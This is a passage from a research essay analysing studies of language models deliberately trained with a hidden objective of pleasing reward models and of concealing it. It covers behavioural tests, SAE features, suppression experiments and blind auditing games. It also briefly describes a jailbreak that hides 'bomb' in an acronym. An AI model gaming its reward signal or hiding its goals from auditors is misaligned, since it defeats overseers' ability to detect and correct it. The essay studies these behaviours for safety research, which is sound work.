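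Another test used biases that appear nowhere in the training. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a preference for bullet points or certain words. They then asked a question about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In some versions the article attributed the preference to reward models, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

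The change of owner is what makes this informative. Models are suggestible, and one that has just read about the virtues of bullet points may use them for no deeper reason. Suggestibility should work about equally well whoever likes the bullet points. A reward-model sycophant should care who it is. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two differences:

(R_reward model − R_other)_after training − (R_reward model − R_other)_before training

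where R is the rate at which answers follow the new preference. For Haiku this came to 11 percentage points. For Llama there was only a small increase, with confidence intervals that largely overlapped.

The replication passes one test of generalization and nearly fails the other. The simplest reading is that the two models learned different things. Haiku's result supports an aim that extends beyond the listed biases, but the 11-point shift is modest, and habits could still explain much of its behaviour. Llama's behaviour fits an aim tied to the Oxford study at least as well as it fits a general one. If that is right, the statement that the Llama model "has internalized an objective towards reward model sycophancy" is stronger than its behaviour supports. The models differ in size, developer and training method, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the different results.

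A weak result on this test is hard to interpret, however, because a related measurement can miss even a target that researchers planted themselves. Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please one party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. They then used documents to teach each version that some party preferred a certain coding style. In their first attempts, the versions shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the measurement did not reveal which party each version had been trained to please. The models' written reasoning showed why. For example, after a version trained to please the leadership was taught that European law favoured one style, it wrote in its reasoning that the leadership must endorse European law, and it adopted the style.

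Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It could easily happen with the news articles too. If a model has the objective of getting high scores from reward models, and reads that an academic reviewer likes bullet points, it might reasonably infer that reward models also like them. It would then use bullet points in both versions, and the gap would shrink even though the model still had the objective.

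Their remedy was to put the two parties in conflict. In one condition the grader prefers style f and the other party prefers the opposite, and in the second condition they swap. The measure is

R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

When the documents set the grader against users, the model can no longer guess that everyone agrees. On short Python tasks with these documents, the version trained to please graders now showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. However, the version trained to please users also leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to that version's training than to the measurement, partly because the unmodified model already leaned the same way.

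Putting the preference in the prompt is also risky because a model may see it as a trap. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that did so and sided with the party other than the grader. The researchers used documents partly to avoid this, and partly because a model may not believe an odd claim in a prompt. Llama's concealment training rewarded it for steering away from any talk of reward models, so an article about them might trigger that avoidance instead of the hidden objective.

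A fairer version of the news-article test would state opposite preferences for reward models and the academic reviewer in the same prompt, then swap the preferences. This would also avoid the shortage of held-out biases, because researchers can invent as many new preferences as they like. If Llama still didn't favour the reward models' preferences over the reviewer's, the case that its aim is limited to the Oxford list would be much stronger.

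## What do features active on the assistant's turn show?

In behavioural tests, Haiku seems to have an aim that extends slightly beyond the Oxford list, while Llama's may not extend beyond it. These tests don't show whether anything inside either network corresponds to the aim. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Haiku and found a feature for the reward-model biases that is active whenever the model is about to reply, even when the conversation has nothing to do with any bias.

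### A feature for the Oxford study

A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features was trained on the finished Haiku model. The training text resembled pretraining data and included the invented documents about the Oxford study, but no conversations and none of the examples of biased answers. The absence of conversations matters because a transcoder trained on chats could easily have learned a feature for "the assistant is about to speak", which researchers looking for a hidden objective might have mislabeled as part of that objective.

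On that kind of text, one feature is active almost only where a passage mentions the study or the biases the study describes. Lindsey and colleagues then tested it on 100 short questions and statements formatted as chats, each ending with the assistant token. The feature was active in all 100. When they removed the chat formatting and kept the words, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which touches on the bias towards rhyming verses.

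They found five more features that seemed related to the biases, although the passages that activate these most strongly are harder to interpret.

| Feature | Active with chat formatting | Active without it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-study feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

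A hundred prompts are enough to show that the feature is active in nearly all short chats of this kind. If it were active in a share p of them, the chance of finding it in 100 out of 100 would be p¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is under about 0.97. Long programming sessions might be different.

The words were the same in both conditions, so the formatting must activate the feature. The attribution graphs support this, since the bias features receive most of their input from features for chat formatting and for AI. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has "absorbed" the biases into its Assistant character and is "thinking" about them whenever it plays that character.

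### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) later set out the general view behind this reading. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, because it has to predict what people in stories, speeches and forum threads will say next. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the chat model's replies are the network's predictions of what the Assistant would say. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals to the network itself but willing to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

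On this view, the network retrieves what it has learned about the Assistant at the assistant token, so that is the natural place to find a feature like Haiku's. But a model can also learn facts about the character from text, without any rewards. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of this.

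The same could have happened to Haiku before it was trained with any rewards. The invented documents are about chatbots trained with reward models, and the Assistant is one. A network that had only learned this might activate the concept at every assistant token even if the Assistant didn't have the hidden objective, just as a novelist can keep medicine in mind while writing dialogue for a doctor who doesn't care about curing anyone.

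### Knowing about the biases and wanting to satisfy them

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a concept in a network from finding an attitude, such as a belief or a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete thought, we wouldn't know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, or is merely supposing it. "Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate" and "satisfy the reward models' preference for chocolate" use much the same concepts, but only the second would be an objective.

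Chalmers doesn't rule out that a feature could stand for an attitude as well as a concept, but thinks it is not obvious from published work that SAEs pick up attitudes such as goals. One of his examples is a feature in an earlier Claude model that researchers had labelled "sycophancy". It is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, let alone a plan to do it. Chalmers also thinks it is unclear how to train a goal detector without independent information about the system's goals. A model organism supplies some of that information, though calling its objective known involves some circularity.

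Haiku's main feature has another weakness as an explanation, which is that it doesn't vary. Write A for "the feature is active" and B for "the answer contains a planted bias". If A holds in every chat, then

P(B | A, chat) = P(B | chat)

and learning that the feature is active does nothing to help predict which answers will contain a bias. It is active when the user asks for a poem and equally active when the question gives the model no opportunity to exploit anything.

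Lindsey and colleagues reply that the always-active features keep the model ready to act on its biases, and the subject of the conversation triggers the behavior. When Haiku adds a verse about its poem, the graph shows bias features and poetry features jointly activating features for appending something to a finished text. A feature that is always active can still contribute to a behavior, just as oxygen contributes to a fire even though it is also present before and after. This reply is reasonable, but it rests on evidence about what the feature influences, and the 100 out of 100 result adds nothing to that evidence.

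The percentages also measure only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. A feature may well become more active when a user mentions law or poetry, and that change would be more informative. Two of the related features are active in only 19% and 68% of chats, so one could check whether those are the chats where a bias applies.

A feature active in every chat can be real and useful without having anything to do with a goal. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) examines SAE features that are active on a large share of all tokens. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions these features occupy and trained a new SAE, few such features came back, so the pattern seems to come from the model's activations rather than from accidents of SAE training. Many of the features tracked routine information, such as position in the text or parts of speech.

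### Standing signals from facts alone

Training on documents can produce a standing signal by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, 20 of which had learned only false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and through its original version, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

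δ_j = average of (h_trained,j − h_original,j)

Here h is the model's activation in its middle layer and j is the token's position. The texts had nothing to do with baking, but when Minder and colleagues translated δ into words for one of the cake models, the top result was "Culinary". Although nobody had rewarded the model for bringing up cakes, it started writing out a method for baking one when they added δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

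Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by keeping that subject active all the time. In a test on three models, removing the direction δ made all three worse at predicting the cake documents and others like them, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training documents, even at a ratio of one to ten, weakened the traces considerably, although one of the models then learned the false facts less well.

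This can't fully explain Haiku's feature, which was almost inactive on plain text. But chat training could build up a similar signal that is confined to chats. If the training conversations share oddities from the Oxford list, the model may do better by keeping that list active throughout every conversation. Such a signal would help produce the biases without the model needing approval from reward models as its goal.

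### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues searched the finished Llama replication with a more ordinary tool, a public SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the unmodified Llama, without the Oxford documents. For each feature, they summed its activation on the assistant token across all the prompts in their preference data. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals, and one of these, feature 30277, looked interesting.

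The ranking favours features that are strongly active at the start of every reply, as Haiku's feature is. But feature 30277 stood out for its activity later in the reply, at the tokens where the model applies a bias. It is active when the model puts a country's population in brackets, writes an unnecessary decimal, recommends a film, tells the user to vote or turns a contrast into a compare-and-contrast list. It is also active on the synthetic documents, where they mention the Oxford study or describe a bias. A feature whose activity tracks the behaviour is better evidence than one that is always active, and Sheshadri and colleagues take this pattern to suggest that these diverse habits share a mechanism.

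The label is less convincing. In the summary at the top of their post, they call the feature "related to reinforcement learning", but the body of the post shows that in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical writing, and only partly to machine learning. The machine-learning part may explain why the feature took on a new use during training. Still, reinforcement learning is only one branch of machine learning, and someone who found the feature in the original model would have been very unlikely to guess that it concerned what reward models rate highly.

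Some of feature 30277's activity may reflect its original meaning, technical style. Decimals and bracketed figures are common in technical writing, but film recommendations and reminders to vote are not, so technical style can't explain all of the activity. A simple way to find out how much it explains is to run the biased answers through the original Llama. If 30277 is active on the same tokens there, the planted training didn't create the link. Sheshadri and colleagues instead examined the original model on ordinary conversations. Marks and colleagues note that SAE features usually represent similar concepts before and after chat training. That supports using an SAE from the original model, but it also makes it more likely that 30277 still responds partly to technical style.

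The examples of feature 30277 being active don't include the verse about the poem or the call to 9-1-1, so it is unclear whether the feature is also active when the model shows held-out biases. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game with Llama, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

Labels can also mislead because a feature may be inactive when the behaviour it is named for occurs. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a preliminary study, tested models in situations where lying helped them reach a goal. Features with the automatic label "deception" were rarely active when the models lied strategically. In a separate test about insider trading, patterns across many unlabelled features, which a search by label would have missed, did distinguish deceptive answers from compliant ones.

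### Features that separate hiding from confessing

The Llama model's concealment training used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one admitting the model's odd habits and their cause and the other covering them up. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier independent analysis of 3,573 such pairs. Hoffend ran each answer through the finished model, averaged the model's activations over the whole answer and converted the average into SAE features. Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers. One of them, 6725, responds to stock phrases in which an AI describes itself as designed to be helpful, and another, 53054, responds to praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject.

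Since the answers are fixed texts, a feature might simply respond to how they are worded. As a control, Hoffend also ran them through the original Llama, which has nothing to conceal. The follow-up adds the two intermediate stages. In this table a positive number means that the feature was more active on concealing answers than on confessing ones:

| Feature | Original Llama | Documents only | After DPO | After concealment training |
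|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Feature 57634 is not among the 43 because its difference fell far short of significance. It separates the two kinds of answer better in the original Llama than in the finished one, so in the original it is probably just responding to the wording. About half of the difference for 53054 was also present in the original Llama. For that feature, the first column suggests that training on the documents removed an existing difference and concealment training restored it at about twice its original size, whereas Hoffend writes that such deflection features emerge only after concealment training.

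Feature 33404 is the most instructive. The planted training clearly produced the difference in its activity, which is largest in the model trained only on the documents. Hoffend suggests that the feature is a crude "hide this" signal, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model at that stage readily revealed its objective when questioned. If the feature is strongest in a model that doesn't conceal its objective, it is a poor sign of an intention to conceal.

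The statistics need some correction. Testing 65,536 features lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Feature 4028 is listed as passing, but its p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶ is about six times too high. The original write-up also describes paired tests, which compare the two answers to each prompt, but the code treats the answers as independent samples. Hoffend acknowledges in the follow-up that paired tests would have been more appropriate. Ignoring the pairing usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the corrected count could as easily be higher than 43 as lower.

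A bigger limitation is that Hoffend fed in each answer without its prompt or chat markers. Haiku's bias feature was active in only 1% of texts without those markers, so this procedure would probably miss a similar feature in Llama. When Hoffend included the full conversation in the average, the differences disappeared. The concealment features also failed to distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones in the other preference data. They may be evidence of how Llama hides its habits, but they provide little evidence of why it has them.

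### The comparison nobody has made

Three versions of Llama should make it possible to separate knowledge from motive. One was trained only on the documents, the plain fine-tuned one failed the held-out test, and the preference-trained one passed it. The obvious experiment is to measure feature 30277 in all three, on the assistant token and on identical biased answers.

If the feature is about equally active in all the models, it reflects knowledge of the Oxford study, or perhaps just the style of the text. If it is much more active in the preference-trained model, and stays weak in the fine-tuned model even where that model adds a trained bias, it would be a serious candidate for part of a general objective. Hoffend's measurements across three training stages are a partial version of this experiment, but they cover four other features and leave out the fine-tuned model, which someone might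 have to train again from the published data. The equivalent test for Haiku would be to measure the Oxford-study feature after training on the documents but before any training with rewards. Only Anthropic can do this while the weights remain private.

It would also help to vary whose approval is at stake. Hoffend told the Llama model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some new trait, such as bullet points, and sampled 2,250 answers. The answers had the trait 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time respectively. This is only weak evidence that reward models have no special status for Llama, because there was no condition without a stated preference and the automatic checks were so loose that any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points. The published code also sends the prompts without chat formatting, so the Assistant character may have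 had little effect on the answers. Hoffend suggests checking whether the concealment features respond differently when the prompt names different evaluators, and the same check would be useful for feature 30277.

Even if 30277 appeared only in the model that generalises, that would still be a correlation, and such correlations can be spectacular and mean very little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, 300 sentences of the type "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the other person's name. The model got 61 wrong, and among 24,576 SAE features the one that best marked its failures was number 17,491. Its effect size was

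d = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / pooled standard deviation = 2.93

where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The feature's automatic label is "cryptographic keys". In 45 of the sentences one person gives the other "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of these. It was tempting to conclude that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of who was who.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution while the model processed those 45 sentences. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have recovered, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. With four other random samples of sentences, the model still had trouble with "the keys", but a different feature ranked highest. As they point out, removing one feature at one layer can miss a cause that is spread over several features or acts earlier in the network.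 The trouble with "the keys" may therefore still have an internal explanation that involves neighbouring features.

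## Does suppressing those features change what the model does?

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's reward-model bias features while it answered three requests, and the answer changed each time. Intervening on GPT-2's "keys" feature was less effective.

### Two behaviours that training never rewarded

In one example, the user asks for a one-line poem. Haiku writes a line beginning "Roses are red", then adds a rhyming verse about the task that opens "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". It adds a verse like this about 85% of the time, although adding one is among the five held-out biases.

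The unwanted verse starts at the word "And", so Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for that word. In the graph, chat formatting activates the bias features as usual. The bias features and poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding to a finished text, and two of these groups make "And now" more likely. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of a verse from about 48% to about 12%. The 48% is presumably lower than the 85% because it describes one point in one answer, not the share of whole answers that contain a verse.

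Another user asks for some top law schools. Haiku lists five, mentions their job placement rates and starts a new paragraph. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from there. In 42%, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 (a held-out bias), and in 56% it told the user to vote (a trained bias). Only one continuation did neither. The rates are high partly because the model has already answered the question and started another paragraph, so it has to add something.

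In this graph, the bias features and features for law together promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way", and activate features for reporting emergencies to the authorities and for voting and civic duty. With the bias features suppressed, 3 of 50 continuations mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

The intervention made both reminders rarer. If it had blocked only the reminder to call 9-1-1, the model would probably have written the reminder to vote instead, because either one would fill the same paragraph. The number of continuations with either reminder fell from 49 in 50 to 3 in 50, which is far too large a drop to be chance. None of the 50 contained a reminder to vote, but the true rate could still be about 6%, since a rate that high would produce no reminders in 50 samples about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

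### Chocolate has a route of its own

The third request is for the best soup ingredient, in one word. Haiku answers "Chocolate", which its training rewarded. The bias features contribute only weakly to this answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the influence comes from features unrelated to reward models or even to chocolate, such as features for herbs and aromatics, which directly promote the word "chocolate".

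Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training gave the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate when the subject is recipes, and strengthened the more general route through the bias features. Even so, when they steered the bias features negatively, the model's answer changed to "vegetables".

So within the same network, the general-objective hypothesis better explains the verse, and the separate-habits hypothesis better explains most of the push towards chocolate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a similar mixture in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. When the model continues a numbered list with "4", one mechanism supplies the next item in any ordered sequence, while another copies the pattern of the list so far.

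It would be tidy if held-out behaviours always used the shared features and trained behaviours always had routes of their own. The reminder to vote doesn't fit. One way to compare the cases is the share of a behaviour that disappears under suppression:

D = 1 − (rate after suppression / rate before suppression)

D is 0.75 for the verse, 0.86 for the call to 9-1-1 and 1 for the reminder to vote. The reminder to vote fell the most, although it is the only one of the three that was trained. The prompt may explain this. The invented documents connect voting with political discussions, and a question about law schools is not really political, so it might not have triggered a narrow habit. Adding chocolate is also easier to learn, since it takes one word in a predictable place, whereas a reminder to vote needs a change of subject. Measuring D for all 52 biases, on prompts where each one plainly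 applies, would show whether rewarding a behaviour usually gives it a route that doesn't depend on the suppressed features.

### Suppression can do more than remove a feature

Lindsey and colleagues define inhibition as setting features to a negative multiple of their original value, rather than to zero. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) distinguishes the two operations. Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution without adding a new signal, while negative steering pushes the model away from the concept.

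The difference is important for the soup. As a simplification, suppose the model answers "chocolate" when

h + b > v

where h is the push from recipe features, b is the push from the bias features, and v is the push towards "vegetables". With invented values of h = 5, b = 1 and v = 4, chocolate wins by 6 to 4. Switching off the bias features leaves 5 against 4, so chocolate still wins. But setting them to −2 times their original value turns b into −2, and vegetables win by 4 to 3. A weak connection can therefore change the answer if someone pushes on it hard enough.

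The change from "chocolate" to "vegetables" shows that the bias features can influence the answer, which is all Lindsey and colleagues claim from this result. It doesn't show that Haiku needed those features to say "chocolate". The drops in the other two examples may also be partly due to pushing the features in the opposite direction.

There is a reasonable argument for pushing, however. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that researchers often have to overcompensate because the features they have found capture only part of a mechanism. In one example, where a model completes an acronym with "DAG", they had found six features for putting a D in first place but only one for putting an A in second. Reversing that one feature had little effect on the answer until they reversed it five times as strongly. Setting a feature to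 zero may therefore leave most of a concept intact elsewhere and make the concept look unimportant.

They call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc", and they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. This makes the size of an effect hard to interpret. Results at a range of strengths, including zero, would be more informative than a single number.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

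*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly adds that removal suggests necessity only for a particular range of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context.

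In the Haiku experiments, the bias features seem to be largely necessary for the verse and the call to 9-1-1. On these two prompts, the only ones with measured rates, the behaviors still appeared 12% and 6% of the time with the features suppressed. The features may be entirely necessary for the reminder to vote. Negative steering cannot show whether they are necessary for the chocolate.

The bias features are not enough by themselves to produce the biased behavior. The main one is active in almost every short chat, yet the model doesn't put a verse about poetry in an answer about law schools. Activating them while the model processes a text about law might still be enough to make it add a reminder about 9-1-1. Lindsey and colleagues report no test of this for the hidden objective, though they did activate features in other experiments. In one, they replaced the Texas features with California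 features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The missing test would work better on plain text than on ordinary chats, where the bias features are already active. One could take an article about law schools, in which these features are normally inactive, activate them and see whether Haiku starts telling readers to call 9-1-1. If it did, that would be good evidence that the features can produce the behaviour when the subject is relevant.

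Removal tests also have a known blind spot. Where two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing one changes nothing, because the other still produces it. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that interpretability researchers will systematically miss such causes. Chocolate is a plausible case. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the bias features and the direct recipe route separately and then together, setting each to zero rather than to a negative value. The answers should then depend on how the routes combine:

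| Suppressed | Either route is enough | Only the recipe route is enough | Both routes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Bias features | Chocolate | Chocolate | Something else |
| Recipe route | Chocolate | Something else | Something else |
| Both | Something else | Something else | Something else |

Suppressing only the bias features could not distinguish between the first two possibilities, even though in one of them the shared features can produce the behaviour on their own.

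A path in an attribution graph is not enough to establish dependence either. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. In the same way, chat formatting may activate the bias features, and those features may promote a verse, even if the model would have written the verse without the formatting. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that the method almost guarantees that the effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. Changes in the model's final output are a more demanding test, and all three Haiku examples include one.

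### The controls that are missing

To check that an effect is specific and not the result of general damage to the model, researchers usually suppress unrelated features that are about as active, with the same strength, and see whether the behaviour survives. Here, they would also have to choose the most effective layer for the unrelated features, since Lindsey and colleagues may have chosen the layer for the bias features that way. They report no such control for these examples.

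The soup result gives some reassurance that the intervention didn't damage the model's ability to discuss food, since "vegetables" is a good answer to the question. The law-school percentages are harder to interpret because they don't show what the other 47 continuations contained. Those continuations would suggest a specific effect if they were other remarks about law schools, but damage to the model if they were gibberish.

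Another example in the same work comes closer to the right design. A user hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asks how to make one, and Haiku spells out the word without refusing. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it had not connected the word with the request to make something. When they activated a feature for making a bomb, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally, but these didn't make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength, and the highest probability of refusal was 6%. A similar control for the hidden objective would use features for universities, academic studies or machine learning, which are close to the Oxford study in subject but don't represent the biases.

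Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ran a fuller set of tests at OpenAI, starting with a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts to estimate which SAE features contributed most to the bad answers. They then took the top 100 features and, one at a time, suppressed each in the misaligned model and activated each in a separate, well-behaved model. They compared the results with the typical effect of steering random features. For many of the 100 features, suppression reduced misalignment in the first model and activation produced it in the second.

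Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that one feature was the strongest at producing two quite different faults: misaligned answers, which it raised by 53%, and undesirable agreement with a user's beliefs, which it raised by 40%. They named it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political writing and steering with it made the model's answers provocative and aggressive. A feature that produces both faults can therefore be closer to a tone of voice than to a shared bad objective.

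It is still informative that the oddities share features, because related behaviours don't always do so. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tested sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise in two small open models. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations for each behaviour and steered along one direction at a time. Steering mainly changed the targeted behaviour and had much smaller effects on the other two. If Haiku's oddities were equally separate, suppressing one group of features would be unlikely to reduce all of its verses about poems, calls to 9-1-1 and reminders to vote.

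Calling the suppressed features "one group" slightly overstates how uniform they were, though. Lindsey and colleagues assemble such groups by hand, and three of Haiku's five related bias features are inactive in some chats, so the set they suppressed may have varied between prompts. A common label can be misleading. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during", they found no single feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they tried, though every prompt led to the word. Suppressing only the main Oxford-study feature on every prompt would be a cleaner test of whether the behaviours linked to the hidden objective share a cause.

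### A motive or a remembered list

If suppressing the bias features changes what Haiku does, that shows Haiku was relying on them, but not what they were for. Suppression may remove Haiku's motive for pleasing reward models, or it may only prevent Haiku from using what it remembers of the Oxford study.

The experiments are evidence against the knowledge-only hypothesis, which predicts that Haiku would keep adding the verse and the call to 9-1-1 with these features suppressed. They don't rule out imitation, because a model that has learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents also needs to remember what those systems do.

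*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ambiguity is hard to remove. If every change in a text's sentiment also changes its topic, no method can separate the two using those texts. Similarly, following the Oxford list and pleasing the reward model always went together while Haiku was earning rewards. By the paper's standard, an experiment like the one on the verse can support the claim that the intervention changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found the one mechanism responsible.

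Suppressing the bias features and repeating the news-article test could show whether the features carry a motive or only the Oxford list. The article states a new preference that isn't on the list, so the model doesn't need to remember it. In the original test, training had widened Haiku's gap in favour of reward models by 11 percentage points. That increase should shrink if the features carry a motive and persist if they carry only the list.

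This would take a fair number of samples. The comparison involves four rates, for reward models and for others, with and without suppression. With n answers behind each rate, the standard error is at most

√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1/√n

so detecting the loss of all 11 points at three standard errors would take up to about 750 answers per condition. A cheaper check is to suppress the features while the model continues a plain-text passage about the Oxford study. If it can still list the biases correctly but no longer acts on them in chats, suppression has removed something other than memory.

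### Three prompts, and no test on Llama

Sampling more continuations would make the law-school percentages more precise, but they would still cover only one question about law schools. If suppression worked on a share p of suitable prompts, the chance of three successes out of three would be p³, which exceeds 5% when p is above about 0.37. This calculation assumes that the prompts were a random sample, but Lindsey and colleagues say they chose examples where their method had revealed something interesting. They did label and group the features before measuring the effects of suppression, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

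The graphs are also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. They include "error nodes" for activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they normally show only active features, so they leave out any feature that matters because it is inactive. They also treat attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text, as fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues normally keep attention fixed during interventions too, which can change the result. In the bomb example, Haiku eventually refuses when it begins a new sentence. Switching off the features for new sentences made it refuse more directly when attention was fixed, but made it keep helping when attention could change. Repeating the Haiku experiments with attention fixed and with attention free to change would show whether the drops depend on this choice.

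Sheshadri and colleagues report when feature 30277 is active in the Llama replication, but they don't report trying to suppress or strengthen it. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, the independent analysis that Hoffend followed up, likewise treats its findings as correlations because nobody had steered or removed the features. Feature 30277 came from a list of strongly active features, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing found fewer features that changed behaviour when they chose them by differences in activation than when they chose them by estimated contribution. This gives some reason for caution about assuming that 30277 affects behaviour.

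Outside researchers could run this experiment, unlike the Haiku ones, because the Llama weights and the SAE are both public. They could suppress feature 30277 at several strengths, starting at zero, and ask questions like those in the original test of five trained and five held-out biases. The other 19 features on the list would serve as controls. If suppressing 30277 reduced the held-out behaviours and suppressing the controls did not, Llama would probably have a shared mechanism like Haiku's. If suppressing 30277 reduced pointless decimals and bracketed populations but did not affect the verses, the feature would look more like one for technical style.

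## Which methods found the objective without being told what it was?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from researchers who already knew the hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote their test questions from the list of biases, and Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features that they had already linked to the Oxford study. Such work can confirm that a model has an objective, but someone investigating an ordinary model has no list to start from. They have to work out which of millions of features to examine and which of countless possible questions to ask.

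In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed feature 30277 among 20 candidates because they could recognise bracketed populations and reminders to vote as planted biases. An investigator without the list of biases couldn't have recognised them as planted.

### Four teams and one model

Anthropic gave the original Haiku model to four teams of researchers who didn't know its objective, to see whether they could find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could use the model only through an API, as outside customers do. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

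VentureBeat describes two of the techniques but doesn't say which team used which. One was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it revealed its objective more readily. The other was to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocuous questions. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the SAE in that audit had been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access".

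The game can't show how much the weights contributed, because each team had either both the weights and the data or neither. The experiment was also very small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a 25% chance that it was the team with only the API.

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that if the people who are best at finding hidden goals examine a model and find none, "that will provide some assurance". The fourth team's failure suggests that finding none provides little assurance when the investigators can only talk to the model.

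### Auditors that can play more than once

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors for good statistics. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with agents built on language models. This let them start many agents from the same position and compare success rates with and without a particular tool.

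The investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and examine its features. In one example, the agent's interpretability tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the target.

A single agent found Haiku's hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Bricken and colleagues ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, if n runs each succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

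1 − 0.87ⁿ

which reaches 42% with only four runs and 75% with ten. Pooling many runs therefore helped less than independent runs would allow. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent often failed to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

The figures may also be too high because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game. They took steps to avoid overfitting but acknowledge the problem.

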